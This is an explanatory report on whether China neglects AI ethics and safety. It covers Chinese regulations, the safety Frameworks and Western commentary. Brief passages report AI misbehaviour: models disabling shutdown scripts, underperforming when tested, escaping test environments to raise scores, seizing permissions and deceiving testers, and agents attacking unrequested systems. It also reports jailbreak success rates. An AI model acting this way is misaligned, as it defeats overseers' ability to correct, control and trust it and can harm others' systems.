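# Is the Western belief that China neglects AI ethics and safety accurate?

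## What do people in the West believe about China and AI safety, and how has that changed?

Many politicians, company leaders and commentators in the West, above all in the United States, believe that China does not care about the ethics or safety of artificial intelligence (AI). They often cite this as a reason not to regulate or slow AI at home, arguing that restraint would achieve little if a careless rival carried on. Specialists on China have disputed the belief since at least 2019. Their critics respond that China does not put its AI principles into practice, or that the principles help the Communist Party control speech.

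It is hard to establish how many people hold this belief, because the evidence consists of statements by prominent people, and several of the clearest descriptions come from people who think the belief is wrong. One of them is Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, he wrote that the logic of "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" pervades American policy and technology circles. Opponents tend to quote a position at its bluntest, and people who hold something like this one, such as the leaders of the American AI company Anthropic, state it with more qualifications.

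### Terms and institutions

AI ethics covers fairness, privacy, dignity and accountability in how people build and use AI. AI safety aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse or through loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The American argument is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks.

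Chinese officials use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and they apply it to technical faults, public order and threats to Party rule. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter article for the American think tank SCSP, notes that the word makes frontier risk, public safety and regime security harder to tell apart. When a Chinese minister calls AI *anquan* a priority, a Western reader may take it as a promise of safety or a warning of censorship, and either reading can be partly right.

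The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It oversees content rules, algorithm registration, security assessments and the labelling of AI-generated media. It also guides TC260, the committee that writes cybersecurity and many AI safety standards and published the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Lee groups the CAC with the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, as agencies that prioritise control. Lee places the state planning commission and the industry ministry among those that prioritise speed, and these two carry out "AI+", a programme to spread AI through the whole economy. Lee admits that the grouping is rough. The industry ministry, for example, helped to issue the labelling rules.

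### Three separate claims

People who say that China neglects AI safety may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

Some people who say China neglects AI ethics and safety mean that its officials, scientists and citizens do not discuss them. This is the easiest claim to test, because a modest number of serious Chinese discussions is enough to refute it.

Others accept that the discussions and documents exist but believe they have little effect on what companies and agencies do. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, gives a careful version of this view in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*. It describes a large gap between broad ethical principles and the standards, laws and corporate rules that would put them into practice. Other countries have this gap too, but MERICS finds it especially wide in China because the Party sees AI as a means to its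 own vision of government, which puts political security above individual rights. MERICS also sees "genuine concern for AI ethics" in China, alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling.

The remaining claim is that China puts speed first and will never accept slower progress for the sake of safety. This is a prediction, and rules and research papers are only indirect evidence about it, because a government can regulate chatbots strictly and still refuse to hold back its best laboratories.

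### 2017 to 2020: the arms race and the first corrections

At first, people in the West worried about China's strength in AI rather than carelessness about safety. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan that made AI a strategic priority, and prominent Western commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. By 2018 talk of an "AI arms race" was common.

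Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, spent those years correcting this view. His 2018 report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, challenged the idea that Beijing runs AI policy from the top down. It found competing bureaucratic, local and corporate interests, as the magazine Asterisk recalled in its June 2023 interview with Ding, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. If China has many actors with different interests, it is unclear who is meant by the claim that "China does not care" about safety.

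In April 2019 Ding looked back on a year of translating, in an article for the technology site TechNode. He wrote that Chinese outlets translated and analysed big English-language AI stories within a day or two, while English-speaking readers had no comparable view of China. As a result, Chinese debates that nobody translated looked from abroad as if they weren't happening. Ding pointed to a long essay on near-term and long-term AI safety by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He also cited an article for the China Computer Federation by Zhou Zhihua, who leads a laboratory at Nanjing University. Zhou argued that researchers should stay away from "strong AI", roughly human-level machine intelligence, even if it is possible. On privacy, a Chinese research centre had assessed 1,550 websites and apps for the transparency of their policies. Ding thought it reasonable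 to discuss how Chinese ideas of privacy differ from Western ones, but "absolutely dehumanizing" to say that Chinese people do not care about it.

He did not claim that this concern restrained the state. The same article reported that SenseTime and Megvii, two of China's most successful face-recognition companies, were involved in the surveillance of Xinjiang, and that public security was a large driver of Chinese AI development. Ding's evidence refutes the claim that China has no debate about AI ethics and safety, but not the claim that its commitments exist only on paper.

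The phrase "western misconception" comes from an essay by Danit Gal, then a technology adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation. It appeared in *The AI Powered State* (2020), by Ding, Chun and colleagues, a collection from the British foundation Nesta. Gal was surprised that people still thought China lacked debate on AI ethics, and argued that Chinese principles largely matched those of other countries, that the discussions had unprecedented government support, and that China was already investigating how to put the principles into practice, technically and socially. Gal also compared Chinese education, health care, smart cities and social credit with concerns elsewhere, and saw more similarities than differences.

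Matching principles are good evidence that China has a debate, but investigating how to implement them falls short of implementing them. According to an article in Lawfare, courts, companies, journalists and civil society pull American AI policy in different directions, while state mandates and regulators dominate the Chinese process and the state suppresses dissent. On that view, a drawback of government support is that ordinary people have little say in China's debate.

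### 2023 to 2025: regulation, then DeepSeek

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, talk of a race with China turned into an argument that China would take the lead if Western governments regulated AI. Two points Ding made to Asterisk in June 2023 cast doubt on this. Chinese laboratories had needed about a year and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so they were not about to take the lead. They also faced a heavier regulatory burden. Chinese authorities had published draft regulations on generative AI that April, and Chinese companies would have to stop their chatbots from producing politically sensitive text, probably by adding a layer of output censorship that OpenAI did not need.

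Ding and his co-authors looked at about 20 large language models and found that roughly half came with a section on ethics, governance or safety. Most of those sections dealt with bias, fairness and toxic content rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Ding said that discussion of AGI and long-term safety existed in China but was "not as robust and deep" as in Western countries, and he called for more systematic work on the question. The count is based on what developers chose to write down, so it can't show how they tested their models.

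Ding also said in the interview that he thought Chinese concern about bias and fairness had largely spread from Western organisations, while concern about privacy had developed within China. An investigative report on how an algorithm set delivery drivers' deadlines had drawn public attention to the power of such systems. Lao Dongyan, a professor at Tsinghua University, had criticised face recognition in the Beijing metro.

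Some Western governments still saw value in engaging with China on AI safety. The United Kingdom included China in its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Henshall (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, judged China's involvement significant, though questions remained about its cooperation with the United States.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) that came close to the best American systems. Part of Ding's argument was now out of date. He had based his complaint that Westerners overrated Chinese AI on a gap of well over a year between Chinese and American systems, and by May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the American lead at "at least several months". Much of the immediate reaction to R1 was about national power and computer chips. In an interview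 with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared powerful AI to a new country of ten million people, all of them Nobel laureates with expertise in many fields, and asked how that would affect national power.

DeepSeek's success also gave people who thought China was careless about AI safety test results they could cite. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The figure for the American reference models was 8%, according to Anthropic's paper. The gap is large, but it measures one company's protection against misuse, so it is poor evidence about what Chinese regulators or scientists want.

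In August 2025, TIME published Tse's reply to the slogan. Tse argued that Chinese leaders see safety as a condition of speed rather than something to trade against it, and quoted Ding Xuexiang, a senior Chinese official, who had said at Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence while the brakes are out of control. This account of how leaders talk comes from someone who knows the Chinese debate closely and whose organisation exists to promote AI safety in China.

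### How AI company leaders describe China

Anthropic's leaders have written about China repeatedly, and their position is more specific than the belief that China neglects AI safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told a US House committee in June 2025 that AI from authoritarian nations would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever the people building it personally preferred (Clark, 2025). He objects to the political system in which Chinese engineers work, so greater care by those engineers would not resolve his objection.

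In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic acknowledged that growing numbers of people in Chinese laboratories and policy circles worry about AI safety, but said that this had not produced practices on a par with those of American laboratories. This is the paper-only claim applied to companies. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do something dangerous. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks they are most likely to succeed while the United States keeps a large lead, and it urges tighter controls on chip exports to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

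Between June and November 2026, Amodei's essays became more open to talks with China, but he still thought democracies should lead in AI. In June, Amodei (2026) called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He suggested that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies slow down, with coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". In November, Amodei (2026) named China in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as the country with which the United States should pursue coordination on AI safety, and welcomed the two governments' plan for a hotline on AI incidents. He still opposed loosening export controls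 and wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

In his plainest statement about Chinese carelessness, also from the September essay, Amodei writes that "CCP-associated projects will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and alignment risks are the dangers of AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend.) Amodei's own evidence makes this contrast hard to defend. He argues for slowing down because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

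He then says that even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they would be able to dominate democracies by military means. One fear is that China would build AI carelessly and lose control of it. A separate fear is that China would build it competently and use it for conquest or repression. Evidence that China takes safety seriously eases only the first fear, and might even strengthen the second.

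Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September proposal. Karpf was less impressed, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has business reasons to want its Chinese rivals short of chips, so its account of them, though not necessarily false, is worth checking against other sources.

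### The argument that America cannot slow down

The belief does most of its work inside a short argument that the American journalist Derek Thompson says he often hears. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets it out in four steps:

1. America must slow AI development before someone builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control.
2. America cannot slow down unless China does.
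3. China will not slow down.
4. Therefore America cannot slow down.

The step "China will not slow down" is the speed-first claim about China. The opening step rests on a view about the technology, and "cannot unless China does" rests on a view about the consequences of falling behind. The no-debate and paper-only claims are not in the list, but people use them to support the speed-first claim, reasoning that a country that neither discusses safety nor practises it seems unlikely to give anything up for it.

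The claim that China "will not" slow down is ambiguous, though. It could mean that China would refuse whatever others do, or only that it would refuse to slow down alone. The conclusion follows only from the first reading. On the second, China is in the same position as the United States, which implies that the two should negotiate. Thompson noticed that people around the AI industry made this argument with little knowledge of China. They would say "I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defend American strategy with claims about China.

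He put the question to a dozen experts. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, agreed that the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each does worse if it alone holds back. But he doubted that the first to reach superintelligence would win a "decisive strategic advantage", an idea that nuclear security specialists find hard to accept. If he is right, falling somewhat behind would be harmful but survivable, and the "cannot unless China does" argument is weaker whatever Beijing intends. Sheehan also said that Chinese leaders value AI mainly for what it can do for manufacturing, science and other industries, and have not adopted the American conclusion that AGI is close.

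Until recently, a popular answer to this argument was that China was not racing towards AGI, so America had nobody to race. That answer has since lost support. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showing that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese companies are more set on AGI than most people suppose. He told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers and expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. This suggests that Chinese companies leave much of the hard safety work to others, but also that they would have less to follow if frontier development in America slowed.

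Some writers criticize the race itself. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, asks what a lead in AI would consist of, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and engineers also count. He warns that Beijing might respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting while it still could. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and both end up less safe. These arguments are about incentives, so they would hold even if Chinese laboratories were as careless as Amodei says.

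Similar reasoning appears in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his specialist skill within a year and mourns the loss, but he keeps working because other companies would carry on without him: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He also writes that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply.

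### The autumn of 2026

Amodei's call to slow down made the argument public. President Donald Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, and Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. According to a September column in Jewish World Review, China itself "is often viewed as the AI safety threat".

Other Western accounts that season described more precisely what China worries about. Lee argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, while the main tension in China is between control and speed, and the Party's immediate concern is its hold on information, data and social order. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. A government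 can be confident in its power to do this and still take the danger seriously, though its confidence may be misplaced. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credited China with the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, and added that they had not dramatically slowed innovation. This is evidence against the view that regulation must make a country lose the race, but it doesn't prove that China would accept a real loss of speed, since on this account the rules have not yet required one.

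The most direct challenge to the belief came in a November Financial Times article by Samm Sacks (2026), a China specialist at the research institute New America. The article, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic, opens with a claim Sacks often hears from Western commentators, that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. Sacks writes that people use this claim as a pretext for blocking new safeguards in the United States.

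Sacks agrees with much of the criticism. Party control and censorship are central to Chinese AI regulation, and officials reviewing a model before release mainly check that it follows the content rules. But Chinese rules also respond to domestic problems, because the Party needs to appear responsive to keep power. When the technology company Baidu sent a fleet of driverless taxis into Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers caught the leadership's attention. Courts around the country have also ruled in favor of people who lost their jobs to AI. On frontier risk, Sacks points to a September report linked to the CAC that covers attacks on infrastructure and catastrophic loss of control. At first glance, the report could be mistaken for an American or European memo.

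The most telling evidence comes from a visit to China that summer, when many technology companies told Sacks that they were anxious about complying with a new regulation on companion chatbots, which aims to prevent self-harm and suicide among users. Some had withdrawn their AI agents from app stores. Companies do not withdraw products over rules that are never enforced, so the claim that China's rules exist only on paper is wrong, at least for a consumer harm that the state has decided to police. However, the companies spoke privately, the example concerns chatbots rather than frontier models, and nothing in the article shows that China would hold back its strongest systems.

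By December some Western commentators had moved from asking whether China cares about AI safety to asking how long its companies can put it off. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry "to treat as a sideshow".

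## Do China's AI rules address serious danger or mainly control information?

China's binding AI rules deal mostly with what AI systems may say and with harm to consumers. Catastrophic risk and loss of control appear mostly in non-binding documents. Those documents have become far more specific since 2024, and in 2026 regulators began to include some of their content in guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

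| Document | Issuer | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles (2019) | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with universities and companies | AI that benefits society | Voluntary |
| New Generation AI Ethics Specifications (2021) | Expert committee under the science ministry | Ethical conduct in developing, supplying and using AI | Voluntary |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | CAC and other agencies | Security self-assessment and registration | Binding |
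| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 (2024 to 2026) | TC260, under CAC guidance | Countermeasures matched to a list of risks | Voluntary |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI (in force November 2025) | National standards administration | Tests for 31 risks | "Recommended", but required in practice |
| AI ethics review measures (April 2026) | Industry ministry and nine other bodies | Ethics committees that review projects in advance | Binding |
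| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | CAC, jointly with other agencies | Means to detect, block and reverse improper agent behaviour | Guidance |
| AI companion rules (in force July 2026) | CAC and four other agencies | Action on suicide risk, protection of minors | Binding |
| Life-cycle legislation (announced November 2026) | State planning commission | Safety standards from development to deployment | Planned, no date |

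### Ethics principles and the state

The earliest documents set out values rather than duties. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute supported by the science ministry and the city government, led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. The ministry's eight Governance Principles came later in 2019, and MERICS called them the most official formulation of China's approach. The ministry's expert committee added the Ethics Specifications in 2021.

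MERICS warns that familiar words in these texts can mislead foreign readers. "Human rights" in the Governance Principles does not imply support for liberal democracy, and "societal security" means stability as the Party defines it. On this account, Chinese leaders see no contradiction between protecting most citizens from harmful algorithms and using AI against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Chinese data law also puts security before privacy. It restricts what companies may collect but leaves the government almost free to use citizens' data for policing. This is better evidence that ethics is subordinate to the state than the vocabulary is, because it concerns legal powers.

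Citizens have still won protection against companies. In 2019 someone sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing face recognition at its entrance, and won. Other lawsuits followed, and MERICS thinks they are connected to lawmakers' growing attention to face recognition and tighter limits on biometric data. Because the defendant was a business, the case doesn't show that police use of the same technology is limited.

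MERICS also found in 2021 that few companies had turned their ethical commitments into procedures. The face-recognition company Megvii had an ethics committee, but one of its listed foreign members said he had never joined. The April 2026 measures now require universities, research institutes and companies to have a committee review AI projects before they go ahead, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Some high-risk projects need a further expert review. The draft had asked for committees only where conditions allowed, but the final text removed that condition. The supporting standards, which will determine how demanding reviews are, were still being planned that spring.

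### How proposals become rules

Chinese AI rules usually begin well below the top leadership. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) trace this process through Framework 2.0, which TC260 and the national computer emergency centre published with contributions from government-linked technical institutes, universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Ideas from scholars and companies can thus enter an official document before any ministry commits to them. TC260 then develops some of these ideas into technical standards, and the CAC and other ministries can turn them into regulation.

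TC260 can move quickly from a framework to standards. Four months after Framework 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary risk guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

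This makes the Framework a useful forecast of future rules, but an imperfect one because regulators choose which parts to adopt. Sheehan and Singer write that China's binding AI rules have been driven mainly by the goal of controlling politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted a general AI law, but the effort has stalled. Although the State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2023 and 2024 that it was preparing a draft for the legislature, AI Safety in China reported that its 2025 plan referred only to "advancing legislative work". When lawmakers added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, AI Safety in China found that the change created no new obligations for developers. Zhou Hui, a senior scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led one of the drafts. According to AI Safety in China, he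 considers the existing rules fragmented and, like Western critics, thinks they are weakly implemented. He wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival.

The rules on AI companions, by contrast, went from draft to final text in about four months. Regulators conceded some points but became stricter on children. They narrowed the rules to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", which exempts tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft had required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal, while the final version calls for the company to intervene as necessary and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies must offer separate modes for different age groups and obtain parental consent for users under 14, and they may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member.

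These are the rules that worried the firms Samm Sacks met. Like the court rulings in favor of workers who lost their jobs to AI, they protect people rather than the Party's control of information, so China's binding rules are not only meant to control information.

### The security test for chatbots

The standard on basic security requirements shows most clearly what regulators check. Under the 2023 measures, a company that offers generative AI to the public must assess the security of its own service and register it. Ng explained in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for Concordia AI, that these self-assessments largely followed a technical document TC260 issued that February. The standards administration released the final national standard in 2025, and it took effect that November.

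The standard names 31 risks in five categories, which AI Safety in China lists:

- violation of core socialist values
- discrimination
- commercial misconduct
- infringement of legitimate rights and interests
- risks specific to particular fields of use

A company has to address these risks at every stage, by filtering its training data, fine-tuning the model, monitoring users' prompts and filtering the model's answers. A related standard on data labelling sets a minimum of 200 fine-tuning examples per risk, or 6,200 for all 31. The company must also build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language the service supports, and update it at least monthly, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. The company hands over its keyword lists and test data when it registers, so a "recommended" standard works as a requirement.

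One of the five categories, the first on the list, is openly political, and none covers catastrophic risk. The drafters knew about such dangers, because the February 2024 document had told companies to pay attention to deception, self-replication, self-modification and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical weapons, though it contained no concrete tests for them. The draft and final versions of the national standard both omitted this passage.

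Ng had argued that regulators could easily extend the system. For example, if they began to worry about AI-assisted biological weapons, they could add a test for that to the self-assessment. The argument holds because companies already submit the paperwork, but regulators did not use the 2025 standard to extend the system in this way. AI Safety in China reported that TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and safety guardrails, so later standards may cover more.

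The China Media Project's Alex Colville uses the same standard to argue that Westerners misread Chinese talk of AI safety. The political category includes terrorism and threats to national security, which any government would want to prevent, but Colville found sample questions that apply these terms far more broadly. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism. The samples were on sale as a supplement to the standard, and a body that played a key role in drafting the standard helped write them. They are evidence of how insiders interpret the standard, but are not part of its text.

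Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots a few questions. Asked in English to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. The test was small, but the answers fit the standard's incentives. Passing the standard shows that a chatbot avoids forbidden speech and some ordinary harms, but not that it would refuse to help someone make a weapon.

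Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to this standard. Colville infers that the pledge probably uses "safety" as the standard does, putting political security first. The overlap doesn't support that inference, because companies have good reason to help write a test they must pass, whatever they believe about safety.

Chinese rules, including the test, make developers cautious, but mostly about speech. Lee writes that a Chinese developer's most pressing constraint is usually the fear of breaking content rules, because a violation can endanger its future business.

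### Loss of control in the three Frameworks

Chinese officials have written most about loss of control in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which TC260 released to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The Framework treats the danger as a distant possibility. It does not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

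Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence as a cause of loss of control. It also made "preventing loss of control" one of the governing principles. It proposed that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that systems have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. To limit misuse, it called for developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. His commentary for the CAC's website lists national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity together as things to protect, which reflects the full breadth of *anquan*.

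By September 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) was citing industry reports of models that had already disabled a shutdown script, deliberately done worse after noticing a test, or broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. It also warns of models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers and hide their real abilities. It says that AI shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that people should watch whether it will exceed human foresight and control. It calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks.

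| Version | How it presents loss of control | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | A future scenario that nobody can rule out | Mainly general principles and countermeasures |
| 2.0 (2025) | A possible result of a sudden leap in intelligence | A separate principle, human final decisions, circuit breakers |
| 3.0 (2026) | A danger with early signs in existing models | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response, an appendix on managing agents |

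The document also makes innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark they may follow.

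Chinese officials admit that testing lags behind the written rules. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio website, Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Under the planned system, an official from a cyberspace research institute said in the same report, companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks.

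Chinese institutions also differ about how urgent loss of control is. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, it gave loss of control of artificial general intelligence medium-to-low priority because it judged the possible harm very high but the near-term likelihood low. CAICT didn't dismiss the risk, since it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation, but an agency that followed its ranking would spend money on other risks first.

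CAICT was more worried about cyber attacks. It tested 15 Chinese open-weight coding models and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. When testers posed as non-experts, the models produced working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Yet CAICT's regular safety tests had become narrower. Its April 2024 benchmark covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity, while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination (invented facts), as Jeffrey Ding noted in ChinAI.

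The ranking may already be out of date. Framework 3.0, which came ten months later, cites models breaking out of test environments, which weakens the case for calling the danger remote. Earlier that September, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology in the CAC-linked report that Sacks likened to a Western memo.

Some of the concern has reached guidance for companies. The agent guidelines of May 2026 list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. TC260's 90-page report on agents, published the same spring, focuses on more ordinary failures such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and errors that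 spread between systems. It proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

### Control against speed

Lee's main evidence that the Party puts control first is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which a CAC-affiliated journal published in September 2026. Chen described six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not slower development.

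Chen starts with political enemies, as one would expect from the head of an intelligence service. According to The Straits Times, he also wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. His essay therefore supports Lee's account of the Party's priorities and counts against the cruder view that Chinese security officials worry only about speech. It gives less reason to expect restraint, since the dangerous models in his example are American and his answer is to strengthen China's own technology.

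Lee also argues that the people in China who work on frontier risk have much less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries. Xi Jinping has called for "human control" of AI, and Lee asks whose control that would be. Sheehan and Singer similarly describe the fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's. A party that insists on controlling everything important has its own reason to fear AI that nobody controls, so its concern may be sincere even if its motive is selfish.

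The same motive leaves a danger that better testing would not address. Colville points out that some AI safety writers consider the use of AI to help authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion a catastrophic risk in itself. China's rules can restrain companies, criminals and runaway AI agents, but this danger comes from the government that writes the rules.

In November 2026 the state planning commission announced plans for wider legislation. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, the plan covers data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards for a system's whole life cycle. Officials also promised to monitor job losses, protect affected workers and revise outdated rules. The legislation is likely to apply to companies including DeepSeek,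 Moonshot and Alibaba. The announcement gave neither the text of the legislation nor any dates, so it is not yet clear whether the new standards will require tests for deception, self-replication and help with weapons, which the 2025 standard left out.

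## Do China's leaders and scientists take extreme AI risk seriously, and would they accept limits?

Chinese leaders have called for safe and controllable AI for years, and some of the country's most senior scientists have warned that people could lose control of it. There is much less evidence that Beijing would accept limits. The only clear limit it has agreed to with Washington is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Washington has not clearly agreed to any others either.

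### What the leadership has promised

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for several years, and promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The promise is listed among measures on national security, with no agency, standard or deadline attached. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes some results from early the next year. A revised national emergency plan, released on 25 February 2025, added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session that placed AI risks under public security, next to disaster prevention and food and drug safety. These steps gave officials risks to monitor but did not restrict what a laboratory may build.

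Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, China's top science and technology official, gave the sharpest warning at Davos on 21 January 2025, in the speech about brakes that Brian Tse later quoted. He called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and said that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". Concordia AI says that top officials rarely use the term, and that its use in finance had accompanied concrete government action. But Ding did not say what would count as reckless, so nobody can check whether China has kept the promise.

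On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Xi Jinping called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", though much of the session was about making China self-reliant in the technology. He called for the same systems again on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, so that AI is "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). The idea has lasted at the top of the Party, but after fifteen months Xi was still calling for the systems rather than describing them. His specific pledges, none of which constrains a Chinese developer, were 5,000 training places for developing countries, AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

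Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment asked people involved in Framework 2.0 what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They said these dangers were on the agenda, but they did not yet know what they thought about them. Sheehan recounted this in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 discussion with Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council. The leaders' statements are more consistent with this uncertainty than with indifference or a settled plan.

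### The worried scientists and their influence

Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has signed much more demanding texts. In 2024 he and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, co-wrote an article in *Science* with Western researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They urged governments to be ready to halt the development of models that show worrying capabilities. At a meeting in Beijing that year, both men also backed a set of red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

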